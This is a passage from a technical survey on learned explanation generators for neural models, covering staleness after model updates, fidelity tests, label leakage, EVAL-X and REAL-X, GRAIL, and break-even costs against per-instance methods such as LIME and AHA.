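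Throughout the ten updates, the generator trained on LRP was almost exactly as faithful as LRP, and the one trained on LIME was never significantly worse than LIME. Both gave more stable explanations than the methods they were trained on. The generator took 0.004 seconds per review, compared with 0.06 for LRP and 0.9 for LIME with 1,000 samples. Situ and colleagues describe this as up to 100 times faster, but the LIME figures imply a factor of about 225.

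These times exclude retraining. Each category has 20,000 training reviews, and labelling them once with LIME takes about five hours. If users want fewer than 20,000 explanations before the next update, using LIME directly is quicker. Noisier labels or fewer of them would lower this threshold. The method also assumes that $f$ changes in separate steps. A model that learns from every new observation would change again before the teacher finished labelling.

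An RNN could replace the transformer without any change to the replay procedure. Fresh labels are needed because $f$ changes, regardless of the generator's architecture.

### Reading the weights

If the generator took $f$'s weights as part of its input, as Interpretation Networks (I-Nets) do, an update to $f$ would be a new input. An I-Net is feedforward rather than recurrent, and it needs every weight of $f$, so it does not work with a strict black box. Its output describes the whole of $f$ rather than one prediction.

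In Marton, Lüdtke and Bartelt (2022), *Explanations for Neural Networks by Neural Networks*, the output is a polynomial. Let $n$ be 1 if a review contains "not" and 0 otherwise, and let $g$ do the same for "good". The original sentiment model is then

$$f = 0.5 - 0.2\,n + 0.4\,g - 0.6\,ng$$

The last term captures the interaction between the words, which LIME's linear fit could not represent. After the update, the polynomial becomes $0.5 - 0.4\,n$, so a reader can see at once that "good" no longer matters.

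The I-Net outputs a fixed number of terms, each with a coefficient and the index of a monomial (a product of variables). With two variables and a degree of at most 2, the monomials are $n^2$, $ng$, $g^2$, $n$, $g$ and 1, numbered from 0 to 5. The original model is represented by the coefficients 0.5, −0.2, 0.4 and −0.6 with the indices 5, 3, 4 and 1. The I-Net selects each index as a classifier selects a class. With ten variables and a degree of at most 3, there are 286 possible monomials. If the I-Net output a coefficient for every one, the coefficients would rarely be exactly zero, and the reader would get a long list of tiny terms.

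To train it, Marton and colleagues generate random polynomials, fit a small network to points from each, and collect the weights of 45,000 such networks. The I-Net $I$ then minimises the average distance between each network and the polynomial it outputs for that network:

$$L = \frac{1}{|\Theta|}\sum_{\theta \in \Theta} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \big|f_\theta(x_j) - I(\theta)(x_j)\big|$$

Here $\Theta$ is the collection of weights, and $I(\theta)(x_j)$ is the value of the output polynomial at $x_j$. No real data are necessary.

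Once trained, the I-Net produced a polynomial in about 0.003 seconds. Symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits $f$'s outputs, took about 160 seconds per network. But its formulas were more faithful to $f$ with five and ten variables, and the gap narrowed only with 15. The I-Net's errors varied more, and for some networks its polynomial was badly wrong. An owner who updates $f$ once a day can wait 160 seconds, so the I-Net's speed matters mainly for models that change every few minutes or faster.

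An earlier version, *xRAI* (Bartelt, Marton and Stuckenschmidt, 2020), trained I-Nets to recover the function that a network was supposed to learn. For logical formulas, the I-Net was perfectly accurate with four and five variables and 88% accurate with six, and its formula was closer to the intended function than the network was. That is a defect in an explanation of $f$, because the formula corrects mistakes that an engineer would want to find. The 2022 loss avoids this problem by comparing the polynomial with the network's actual outputs.

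*Explaining neural networks without access to training data* (Marton, Lüdtke et al., 2024) replaces the polynomial with a decision tree. The I-Net outputs a feature and a split value for each branching point, and a class probability for each leaf. The alternative is to query $f$ on sample inputs and fit a tree to its outputs, which works poorly if the samples do not resemble the data $f$ was trained on. On eight real datasets with 9 to 23 features, the I-Net's trees agreed with $f$ on 86.2% of test cases on average, compared with 73.2% for the best sampling strategy without access to the training data. Model owners usually have the training data, so this advantage matters most to outside auditors who receive the weights but not the data.

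High agreement can also be misleading. On cervical cancer data, the new I-Net, an I-Net trained on the older kind of synthetic data and an I-Net for another type of tree all scored exactly 84.71%. All three trees may have put every patient in the more common class. The choice of synthetic data mattered a great deal elsewhere, since the older kind lowered average agreement to 50.7%.

Size is the main obstacle. The polynomial I-Nets explained networks with one hidden layer of 25 to 75 units, which have at most about 1,300 weights. The $f$ in the Lifelong Explanation experiments takes up 270 MB, or roughly 67 million weights at four bytes each. An I-Net also flattens the weights into a list of fixed length, so a different architecture requires a new I-Net and thousands of new training networks. Even reordering the hidden units changes this list, although $f$ behaves the same.

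### Running estimates without a generator

If the aim is to monitor which features a changing model relies on, a running average may be enough. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2023), in *iSAGE*, estimate each feature's contribution to the model's accuracy. When an observation arrives with its true outcome, iSAGE starts from the model's average prediction and reveals the features one at a time in random order, filling the gaps with values from recent observations. The fall in the model's loss when feature $i$ is revealed is its contribution, $\Delta_t(i)$. The estimate then moves a small step towards it:

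$$\hat\phi_t(i) = (1-\alpha)\,\hat\phi_{t-1}(i) + \alpha\,\Delta_t(i)$$

Suppose an update lowers a feature's true importance from 0.5 to 0.1. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the expected estimate falls halfway, to 0.3, after 69 observations and is about 0.12 after 300. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the estimate steadier but slower to react.

Muschalik and colleagues compared iSAGE with a method that recalculates importance over a sliding window of recent observations, using artificial streams in which the model changed abruptly and they knew the correct importance values. With frequent changes and a window of 1,000 observations, the mean squared error was 0.038 for iSAGE and 0.420 for the window method, although the window method used 20 times as many model evaluations. With rare changes, the errors were 0.013 and 0.078. After a change, the window still contains old observations, and the method tests the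 new model on them as if they were current.

In a stream of electricity market data, one price feature has no values for roughly the first 20,000 observations. When the values appeared, iSAGE revealed a change in the model that a chart of accuracy alone would not have shown. But iSAGE averages over the stream, so it cannot explain why a bank refused a particular loan applicant. It also requires true outcomes, and a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) still describes incremental explanation methods as preliminary. iSAGE can be useful alongside a generator, because a sudden shift in feature importance is a good reason to check whether the generator's explanations still fit $f$.

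### Auditing the generator

A developer can check for staleness by auditing a random sample of explanations after every update to $f$, and at regular intervals in between in case the inputs drift:

1. Draw a random sample of recent inputs and run the generator on them.
2. Measure the fidelity of each explanation by querying the current $f$ on altered inputs, for example by checking whether it predicts the same class from the selected words alone.
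3. Explain the same inputs with a per-instance method and measure the fidelity of those explanations as a reference.
4. If the generator falls short of the reference by more than a threshold set in advance, retrain it on fresh labels and use the per-instance method in the meantime.

Suppose the developer audits 100 explanations and $f$ keeps its class for 80 of them. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 100} = 0.04$, so the true rate is probably between 72% and 88%. If the rate was 90% when the generator was deployed, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

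The generator may still not be at fault, because an update can change how well any method explains $f$. In the Lifelong Explanation experiments, the fidelity score of the generator trained on LRP fell from 3.96 after the third category to 2.56 after the fifth, and was back at 3.98 after the tenth. LRP's own score fell and rose with it. A developer who compared the generator only with its past scores would have blamed it for a change in $f$, so the reference should come from the same inputs and the current model.

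Say the per-instance method passes on 90 of the 100 inputs. Both methods pass on 78, only the per-instance method on 12, only the generator on 2, and neither on 8. The generator's shortfall is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{100}\sqrt{12 + 2 - \frac{(12-2)^2}{100}} \approx 0.036$$

The true shortfall is therefore probably between 3 and 17 points. If each method were tested on a separate sample of 100 inputs, the standard error would be 5 points instead of 3.6.

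If the threshold is 8 points, the developer should retrain the generator. When two equally good methods disagree on 14 inputs, chance produces a shortfall of 8 points or more in about 3% of audits. A daily audit would therefore raise around ten false alarms a year, so it makes sense to confirm the result with a second sample before spending five hours on new labels. LIME takes 0.9 seconds per explanation, so it can provide the reference for 100 inputs in 90 seconds. Auditing 400 inputs would take six minutes and halve the standard error.

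A random sample can miss a problem in a small group. If an update affects only 1% of inputs, 37% of audits of 100 random inputs will contain none of them. A developer who knows which inputs an update was meant to affect should audit a separate sample of those.

A failed audit does not show what changed in $f$. *Delta-Audit* (2025) subtracts each feature's score before an update from its score afterwards, which for "not good" gives +0.1 for "not" and −0.1 for "good". The scores being subtracted should come from a per-instance method or a retrained generator, because a stale generator would give "not good" the same scores both times and wrongly suggest that nothing had changed. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) calls for methods that take both versions of the model and explain the difference directly.

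## Testing whether generated explanations match the model

Several scores that researchers report for generators, such as agreement with human judgement, can be high even when the explanations misdescribe $f$. Testing fidelity requires changing the input and observing $f$'s output.

### Keeping the selected words, then deleting them

For a rationale, the tester first gives $f$ only the selected words, then deletes those words and gives $f$ the rest. Let $\hat y$ be the class that $f$ predicts for the full text $x$, $f_{\hat y}$ the probability of that class, and $e$ the rationale. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, define two scores:

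$$\text{sufficiency} = f_{\hat y}(e) - f_{\hat y}(x), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = f_{\hat y}(x) - f_{\hat y}(x \setminus e)$$

Higher is better for both. (The scores come from the ERASER benchmark, which gives sufficiency the opposite sign.) The sentiment model gives "not good" a probability of 0.9 for the class "negative", which leads to these scores:

| Rationale | "Negative" from the rationale | "Negative" from the rest | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
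|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| "good" | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| both words | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |

"Not" alone scores better on comprehensiveness, while keeping both words scores better on sufficiency. Keeping the whole text always gives a sufficiency of zero, so a tester should compare only rationales of similar length.

Comprehensiveness can be low for a good rationale if the rest of the text repeats the evidence. When a review contains "great" twice, deleting one may change nothing. Hsia and colleagues deleted from film reviews the 10% of words that an explanation method had ranked highest, and $f$'s confidence in its original prediction still averaged 77.7%.

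### Agreement with people, agreement with a teacher, and stability

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility (whether people find an explanation coherent) and utility (whether it helps them with a task). The stale generator from the earlier example shows that an explanation can be plausible but unfaithful. Its scores for "not good" match the old teacher exactly and are the same every time. Most readers would accept them, but they are wrong for the updated model.

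Human agreement is a poor test of an explanation because $f$ may not reason as people do. *Can I Trust the Explainer?* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2019) used Lei and colleagues' recurrent beer-review model as $f$ because its predictor receives only the words that its generator selects. For one review, the only clearly relevant word for the palate rating was "gorgeous". L2X ranked "taste" and "mouthfeel" among the most important words but did not place "gorgeous" in its top 13. A human judge would probably have preferred L2X's explanation.

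In *GRAIL*, $f$ detects an enlarged heart chamber from an ECG and the patient's age and sex. Cardiologists expect the evidence to be in the QRS complex, the tall spike of the heartbeat. When the explanations could also attribute the prediction to age and sex, the share that ranked the QRS complex first fell from 57.5% to 32.5%, because $f$ relied heavily on age. Their fidelity barely changed (0.598 before, 0.597 after).

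Situ and colleagues' results showed that a generator can be more faithful to the model than its teacher is, so agreement between the two does not measure fidelity. Stability does not measure it either, because a generator that returns the same scores for every input is perfectly stable.

### How a selection can give away the answer

Suppose all reviews read either "the film shines" or "the film drags", both equally common, and $f$ classifies them correctly with full confidence. A generator selects "the" as its rationale when $f$ predicts "positive" and "film" when $f$ predicts "negative". A predictor trained on these rationales learns that "the" means positive and "film" means negative, and it is right every time. But both words appear in every review, so neither is evidence of a review's sentiment.

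This is label leakage, which some researchers call encoding. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define it precisely. Let $E_v$ record whether the generator selected exactly the positions $v$, and let $x_v$ be the words there. A selection leaks if $E_v$ carries information about the class $y$ beyond what the words carry:

$$P(y \mid x_v,\, E_v = 1) \neq P(y \mid x_v)$$

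In the example, the probability of "positive" is 0.5 for a text that begins with "the", but it rises to 1 once we know that the generator selected "the".

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani and colleagues prove that joint training encourages the generator to classify the input itself and encode the class in its choice of features. If the input determines the class, there are no more classes than features, and the loss penalises every selected feature, then a generator trained jointly with its predictor to the optimum selects at most one feature per input. The selection can also encode degrees of confidence, because the predictor can assign a different probability to each possible selection.

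Jethani and colleagues also prove that joint training omits features that only determine which other features matter. Troponin, for example, is a blood marker of heart injury. In patients with chest pain, an abnormal level makes a heart scan useful for predicting death, and a normal level may make a chest X-ray more useful. A jointly trained generator can select the right image and leave out troponin, because its choice of image already reveals whether the level was normal.

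Camburu and colleagues looked for leakage in the recurrent beer-review models. In their example, a model selects only "not" from "not good" and returns 0.1, although "good" also influenced the result. To detect such cases, they fed each selection back into the model as if it were a complete review. If the generator selected the same words again, they concluded that the dropped words had no effect. The selection changed for 15.9% of reviews for appearance, 72.0% for smell and 39.2% for palate. These figures include harmless changes, such as dropping "the" from the end of a phrase. The check can also miss leaks, because a generator that receives only "the" may select it again even if the word was a signal in the full review.

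The reviews that passed this check and had at least one clearly relevant word served as a test for other methods. L2X ranked a word with no effect first for 6.6% of appearance reviews, 13.0% of smell reviews and 12.8% of palate reviews. SHAP did so for 4.7%, 4.2% and 2.7%, respectively. L2X did worse even though, unlike SHAP, it is designed to select words. Camburu and colleagues suspect this is because L2X must select a fixed number of words for every review.

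### Training and testing with random selections

Jethani and colleagues' remedy is to prevent the predictor from learning the generator's code. Their evaluator, EVAL-X, is a network $q$ that learns to predict the class from random subsets of the features:

$$\max_{\eta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log q_\eta(y \mid r \odot x)\big]$$

Here $r$ keeps each feature with probability one half, independently of the input. In the film example, "the" alone appears equally often with both classes in EVAL-X's training, so EVAL-X learns to output 0.5 for it. The leaking generator's accuracy therefore drops from 100% to 50%, while a generator that keeps "shines" or "drags" stays at 100%.

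REAL-X applies the same idea during training. The predictor learns only from random subsets, and the generator learns to select features from which that predictor does well:

$$\max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim g_\beta(x)}\Big[\log q(y \mid s \odot x) - \lambda \sum_i s_i\Big]$$

Jethani and colleagues compared REAL-X with three jointly trained methods on images of handwritten digits. One of these, INVASE, learns by policy gradient. Another, BASE-X, uses REAL-X's optimiser but trains the predictor jointly, so comparing it with REAL-X isolates the effect of the random subsets. All the networks were feedforward.

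| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same pixels |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's predictor could identify the digit from the position of a single pixel, but EVAL-X did little better than chance with the same pixel. On artificial data where one feature determines which others matter, REAL-X always selected that feature, while the other methods selected it 24% to 62% of the time. However, a larger share of REAL-X's selections were irrelevant (3% to 11%, compared with 1% to 3% for INVASE).

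On chest X-rays, EVAL-X's accuracy was between 51.7% and 54.0% for the three jointly trained methods, close to guessing. Two radiologists ranked the selections for 50 X-rays, giving REAL-X an average rank of 1.08 and L2X the worst, 3.57. This ranking is evidence of plausibility, since it shows that REAL-X's selections looked useful for diagnosis.

In these experiments $y$ was the true label, so EVAL-X measured how well the selected words predict the real outcome. To test explanations of $f$, a tester should instead train EVAL-X on the predictions of $f$.

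EVAL-X can also rank a leaking generator above an honest one. In an example from Puli and colleagues, $a$, $b$ and $c$ are independent coin tosses. The class copies $a$ 90% of the time when $c = 1$, and copies $b$ 90% of the time when $c = 0$. A leaking generator selects $a$ or $b$, whichever matters, and hides $c$. Given $a$ alone, EVAL-X expects the class to match it with probability 0.7, but the class actually matches it 90% of the time. The average log-probability is

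$$0.9 \ln 0.7 + 0.1 \ln 0.3 = -0.44$$

An honest generator that always selects $a$ scores only −0.61. Selecting $c$ with the relevant feature gives −0.33, but a limit of one feature rules that out. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one of four image patches, it produced this kind of leak on every image. A developer should therefore allow enough features to include the ones that determine which others matter. Puli and colleagues' own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for any information the choice of features carries beyond their values. With a large enough penalty, every leaking generator ranks below every honest one, if the tester can estimate that information accurately.

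A good EVAL-X score does not establish fidelity either. Hsia and colleagues built explanations from the words most typical of the predicted class, without looking at how $f$ used them. EVAL-X was right 83.7% of the time with ten words per film review and 92.4% with 100, compared with 92.5% for $f$ on full reviews. These words are evidence for the class, but $f$ may have relied on others.

Attributions can also leak the class. *Don't be fooled* (2023) reports that explanation methods given the class as an input, including FastSHAP, can favour features that point to that class. One warning sign is that an evaluator predicts the class better from the highest-scoring features than from the full input. Versions of these methods that explain the whole distribution over classes showed no such leakage.

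### Joint training and a frozen model

The risk of leakage depends on which network scores the selections during training. L2X and VIBI explain a frozen $f$, but leakage is still possible because their approximators train on the generator's selections and can learn its code.

| Network that scores the selections | Examples | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the generator's selections | Lei and colleagues' model, L2X, VIBI | It can learn an arbitrary code |
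| Trained on random selections | REAL-X | It cannot learn the code, but a tight limit can still cause leaks |
| Frozen $f$ | FEX | It cannot learn the code, but the generator can exploit existing quirks |

Suppose $f$ arbitrarily returns 0.6 for "the" alone and 0.4 for "film" alone. The leaking generator then preserves the predicted class every time, even though $f$ was never trained with that generator. A tester who checks only the class would miss the problem. Measuring sufficiency reveals it, because the probability of the predicted class falls from 1 to 0.6, a score of −0.4.

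### Masked inputs that $f$ has never seen

Quirks like these are likely because $f$ is usually trained only on complete inputs. When its confidence drops after a deletion, the unusual masked input may therefore be part of the cause, along with the missing evidence.

Hsia and colleagues show how much the scores depend on such inputs. They wrapped $f$ in a program that detects whether an input is a full text, a rationale or a text with the rationale removed. The program returns the usual output of $f$ for full texts, but sets the probability of the predicted class to 1 for rationales and to 0 for texts with the rationale removed. For the review "not good" with the rationale "not", this would raise sufficiency from −0.2 to 0.1 and comprehensiveness from 0.8 to 0.9, the highest possible values, without changing the prediction for the full review.

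On film reviews, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89. The score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, higher than the 0.38 that LIME achieved without the wrapper. The accuracy of $f$ on full reviews stayed the same. An ordinary $f$ is not designed to inflate these scores, but the experiment shows that they can change greatly without any change in what a user sees.

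We can retrain $f$ on masked inputs, but the explanations then describe the retrained model rather than the original. We can also fill the masked parts with realistic content, so that the inputs stay close to the data $f$ was trained on.

### Realistic replacements for parts of a heartbeat

*GRAIL* divides a time series into regions, such as the waves of a heartbeat, and gives each a share of the prediction using Owen values, a version of Shapley values for grouped features. To remove a region, it generates a plausible substitute with a Gaussian process, a statistical model of curves. It scores the fidelity of explanation methods by the rank correlation between the regions' importance and the change in the output of $f$ when each region is replaced. It runs this test once with generated substitutes and once with unrealistic splices. In all the experiments, $f$ was a convolutional network.

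| Data | Method | Realistic replacement | Unrealistic replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | GRAIL, exact | 0.872 | −0.184 |
| | Integrated gradients | −0.288 | 0.568 |
| ECG | GRAIL, exact | 0.828 | 0.374 |
| | KernelSHAP | 0.662 | 0.478 |

The choice of replacement reverses the ranking of the methods. GRAIL had the best score on all six datasets with realistic replacements, but a competitor beat it on all six with unrealistic ones. Part of GRAIL's lead comes from a test that removes regions the same way GRAIL does. The realistic replacements are also imperfect, and they fit the synthetic data less well than they fit the ECGs, even though GRAIL's lead was largest on the synthetic data. A developer should therefore report scores for both kinds of replacement.

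Because the exact calculation is slow, *GRAIL* also describes two trained explainers. The faster one is a convolutional network trained with FastSHAP's objective, and it provides the thousandfold speed-up mentioned earlier. The other combines a convolutional network with a small transformer and is trained on scores from the exact method. It is 290 to 710 times faster than that method. At run time, it also runs $f$ on the series with parts hidden and uses the results as input, so it does not rely on training alone.

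These are the fidelity scores with realistic replacements. "Mixed" is synthetic data with extra features such as a patient's age might be, and LUDB is a second ECG collection:

| Data | Exact | Slower explainer | Faster explainer | Best of four other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG | 0.828 | 0.776 | 0.556 | 0.646 |
| LUDB | 0.657 | 0.533 | 0.381 | 0.463 |
| Synthetic | 0.872 | 0.556 | −0.183 | −0.114 |
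| Mixed | 0.921 | 0.694 | 0.003 | 0.595 |

The faster explainer's synthetic and mixed scores come from a separate run in which the exact method scored 0.620 and 0.784. *GRAIL* reports the ECG comparison as 0.556 against 0.872 in its main text, but its detailed results list 0.872 for the synthetic data and 0.828 for the ECGs.

The explainer that is a thousand times faster therefore keeps only part of the fidelity on real ECGs and none on the synthetic data. The slower explainer comes close to the exact method on ECGs but also loses a good deal of fidelity on synthetic data.

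The faster explainer did no better when it was trained on realistic substitutes, like those in the test, instead of unrealistic splices. It then scored −0.195 on the synthetic data. *GRAIL* concludes that the response of $f$ to a regenerated region is close to noise on such data, which leaves little for a network to learn. The slower explainer's score of 0.556 suggests that more is learnable than this implies, at least with some queries to $f$.

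### A test before deployment

The test inputs should be new to the generator and preferably to $f$ as well. If the data contain several records from each patient or customer, each person's records should all be on the same side of the split. Otherwise the generator may do well because it has seen similar records from the same people.

To measure the amortisation gap, the developer needs a reference optimiser with a much larger budget than it would have in normal use. The developer can keep doubling the budget until the scores stop improving. If the reference optimiser is a search, its starting points should include the generator's own output, so that it never scores worse than the generator. For GRAIL's exact method, 128 random orderings gave a ranking that correlated at 0.98 with that of the largest run, but the remaining noise was about 14% of the average score.

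Noise in a sampled reference makes the generator look worse than it is. Suppose the true score is 0.4, the generator returns 0.5, and the reference returns 0.1, 0.4 or 0.7 with equal probability. The squared difference averages 0.07, of which 0.06 is noise in the reference. Two independent runs, $r_1$ and $r_2$, solve the problem if the reference is unbiased:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g - r_1)(g - r_2)\big] = (g - a)^2$$

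Here $g$ is the generator's score and $a$ is the true one. The product averages 0.01, the generator's actual squared error. It can be negative for a single input, so it is useful only as an average.

The average gap can be small even when some explanations fail badly. If 95 inputs have a gap of 0.01 and five have a gap of 0.6, the average is about 0.04, the same as if every input had a gap of 0.04. A generator that deletes the wrong word on the input "not good" has a gap of 0.6. The developer should report the median and upper percentiles, and read the worst cases. A random sample of 300 inputs has a 95% chance of including at least one from the 1% with the largest gaps.

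The developer should then repeat the measurements on inputs that differ from the training data, such as reviews of a new product or ECGs from another hospital. The reference has to explain the same inputs, because they may be harder for any method to explain. The developer should also test recurrent generators on sequences longer than the training sequences, since errors in the hidden state can build up over many steps.

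Developers should run these tests on several generators trained with different random seeds. Yang and colleagues' generators gave noticeably different rankings when only the seed changed, so a developer who tests one generator cannot tell a good method from a lucky run. Developers should also report sufficiency and comprehensiveness alongside the gap, because a generator can match the optimiser perfectly on a badly chosen objective.

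### A randomised model as a control

In 2009, researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while scanning its brain. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanation methods have a similar problem, since many produce plausible results for networks with random weights. In the paper's example, a simple classifier could predict the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of an untrained BERT. This was possible because the activations still carried information from the text, even though the network had learned nothing about sentiment.

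The paper therefore proposes running the same analysis on a network with the same architecture and random weights. The result from the trained network should be clearly stronger than the result from the random one, not just better than chance.

For a trained generator, this control requires another round of training, as *GRAIL* points out for its own explainers. If the developer randomises $f$ and runs the existing generator, its scores may hardly change, because its parameters were learned from the trained model. The developer should instead train a control generator on the randomised model, then test both generators' selections on the trained $f$. Suppose $f$ keeps its predicted class for 80% of reviews when given the real generator's words, and for 76% when given the control's. Most of that 80% then comes from words that a generator would select for almost any network.

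The control generator may still be faithful to its own random model, since that model also computes something from its input. Both sets of words therefore need to be tested on the trained $f$.

With $m$ randomised models, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(m+1)$, so a test at the 5% level needs at least 19 controls. FastSHAP took 146 minutes to train on photographs, and at that rate 19 controls would take about 46 hours. A developer who has time to train only three can still report the difference in scores, without claiming statistical significance. Someone who compares many methods or measures should also correct for multiple comparisons, because with 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%.

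*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests milder controls, such as randomising only some layers or using a partly trained version of the network. These help to show where a pattern comes from. If the model is a strict black box, the developer cannot randomise its weights, but can shuffle the predictions of $f$ among the training texts and train a control generator on the shuffled pairs.

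Developers cannot use a control to choose between explanations that fit $f$ equally well. If a review contains "great" twice and either occurrence is enough for $f$'s prediction, generators trained with different seeds may select different occurrences, and both are right. When the selections differ, the developer should compare their scores on $f$. Similar scores suggest that $f$ allows more than one good explanation, and a clear difference means that one of the generators needs better training.

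## Choosing between the generator and fresh optimisation

A developer who needs only a few explanations would get them sooner by running fresh optimisation for each one than by training a generator, however faithful the generator's explanations are. Developers can also combine the two, using fresh optimisation for inputs where the generator is likely to fail.

### The break-even number

Let $C$ be the time it takes to train the generator, $c_g$ the time it takes to explain one input, and $c_o$ the time that per-instance optimisation takes. Then $N$ explanations take $N c_o$ with optimisation and $C + N c_g$ with the generator. The two totals are equal at

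$$N^* = \frac{C}{c_o - c_g}$$

If the generator is no faster than the alternative, it never breaks even.

$C$ has to include the teacher's labels. With $M$ labels that take $c_\ell$ each, and a fitting time of $C_{\text{fit}}$,

$$N^* = \frac{M c_\ell + C_{\text{fit}}}{c_o - c_g}$$

When the teacher is also the method that the generator would replace, $c_\ell = c_o$ and $N^*$ is always larger than $M$, so the generator saves time only after it has produced more explanations than it was trained on. Yang and colleagues' text generator was trained on about 5,000 reviews, which took the teacher 184 seconds each to explain, so it breaks even against that teacher after slightly more than 5,000 reviews. KernelSHAP with 2,000 samples takes 33.4 seconds per review and was more faithful than the generator. Against KernelSHAP, the time spent on labels alone raises the break-even point to about 27,500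 reviews.

If the generator needs retraining each time $f$ changes, the developer has to reach $N^*$ again for every version of $f$. If each version also needs new labels, $C$ applies in full again, though a generator that starts from its old parameters may need less fitting.

### AHA: 4.5 hours of training

AHA, the image explainer in *Learn to Rank*, trains directly on two common fidelity scores, so it needs no teacher. The deletion score is the average probability of the predicted class as pixels are removed from the image, most important first, and lower is better. The insertion score is the average probability of that class as the pixels are added to a blank image in the same order, and higher is better.

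Both scores depend only on the order of the pixels, and sorting gives no useful gradient. AHA therefore sorts softly, so that a region of the image can partly occupy several ranks. For example, if two regions have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, AHA compares them with evenly spaced target values, 1 for the top rank and 0.5 for the second. It gives each region a larger share of the ranks whose targets are closer to its score, then rescales the shares until every region and every rank adds up to 1. Without the random noise that AHA adds during training, the first region gets 56% of the top rank at a temperature of 1 and 92% at a temperature of 0.1. At a temperature of 1, deleting the top region therefore means fading the first region by 56% and the second by 44%. The gradient passes through $f$ back to the scores, so AHA needs gradients of $f$, and $f$ is not a strict black box.

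In the main test, $f$ was a vision transformer. AHA combines a second, frozen vision transformer with a decoder trained to produce the map, and no part of it is recurrent. Training took about 4.5 hours on four GPUs. The table compares AHA with three slow methods and one fast one. Fidelity is the insertion score minus the deletion score for the predicted class, averaged over 50,000 images.

| Method | Seconds per map | Fidelity | AHA breaks even after | AHA with three refinement steps breaks even after |
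|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDA | 13.645 | 0.456 | 1,190 maps | 1,240 maps |
| TIS | 1.167 | 0.496 | 14,070 maps | 26,130 maps |
| ViT-CX | 0.860 | 0.396 | 19,190 maps | 51,760 maps |
| LeGrad | 0.006 | 0.400 | never | never |
| AHA | 0.016 | 0.473 | | |
| AHA, three steps | 0.547 | 0.527 | | |

MDA searches for the best order of image patches separately for each image. TIS and ViT-CX measure how $f$ responds when parts of the image are missing, and LeGrad uses gradients.

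Working backwards from the break-even points in *Learn to Rank* shows that they are based on elapsed time. Training takes 4.5 × 3,600 = 16,200 seconds. Dividing this by 1,190, 14,070 and 19,190 maps gives savings of 13.6, 1.15 and 0.84 seconds per map, which match the differences in the second column. However, training used four processors, while the times per map were measured on one processor of a different type. In processor time, training takes 64,800 seconds, so the break-even points are four times as high, at about 4,750, 56,300 and 76,800 maps. These higher numbers apply to a developer who pays by the processor-hour or who could run the slow method on all four processors at once.

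If training measures the two scores at 8 points instead of 16, it takes about two hours and the break-even points fall to 530, 6,250 and 8,530 maps, with a small loss of quality. The break-even points also depend on $f$. On a vision transformer that divides the image into larger patches, MDA takes 1.8 seconds per map. If training still took 4.5 hours, AHA would need about 9,070 maps, instead of 1,190, to break even with MDA.

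A break-even point compares only times, so it is useful only if the explanations are about equally good. Without refinement, AHA is slightly less faithful than TIS by this measure, and matching TIS raises the break-even point from 14,070 maps to 26,130. AHA was also trained on the two scores that make up the measure. Results on two other fidelity scores, computed on 5,000 images, were mixed. AHA did better than MDA on ROAD (0.555 against 0.498), which fills removed regions with estimates from their surroundings, but worse on MAS (0.471 against 0.497), which considers both the size and the order of the importance scores.

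### Refining the generator's answer

AHA's refinement steps are a limited form of per-instance optimisation. For one image, the decoder takes a few more gradient steps on the training loss, then redraws the map. Three steps improved the insertion score from 0.611 to 0.649 and the deletion score from 0.138 to 0.121, but made each map 34 times slower to generate. Further steps added little. The slowdown hardly matters in a comparison with MDA, but it removes most of AHA's speed advantage over ViT-CX and raises the break-even point with ViT-CX from 19,190 to 51,760 maps.

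The gain also gives a lower bound on AHA's amortisation gap. Three steps raise fidelity by 0.054 on average, so the best possible maps must be at least that much better than the ones AHA produces in a single pass. A comparison with MDA would not have shown this, because AHA already scores higher than MDA.

Some of the improvement may be specific to the scores that refinement optimises. *Learn to Rank* tested this indirectly by taking AHA explainers trained on each of two related vision transformers and applying them to the other. In one direction, refinement raised insertion minus deletion from 0.650 to 0.739, above the 0.715 of an explainer trained for that model, but raised MAS only from 0.417 to 0.427, well short of the trained explainer's 0.471. In the other direction, refinement raised MAS from 0.544 to 0.590, fully closing the gap to the explainer trained for that model.

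Refinement can also reveal a change in $f$ that the generator's output does not reflect. The researchers retrained $f$ on images in which every pair of sunglasses came with a small white circle, and $f$ learned to use the circle. An AHA explainer trained on the old $f$ still highlighted the usual features of sunglasses. Over five refinement steps with the new $f$, the map shifted towards the circle. The evidence consists of example images, and a user would have to run refinement on those particular images to see the change.

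LTX refines every explanation. Barkan, Asher and colleagues introduced it in *Learning to Explain*, which is unrelated to the earlier papers with that title. The LTX generator starts as a copy of $f$ and trains on only 1,000 images, one per class. It then trains for up to 25 more gradient steps on each new image. LTX keeps the map that scores best on a chosen fidelity metric, or the original map if no step improved the score.

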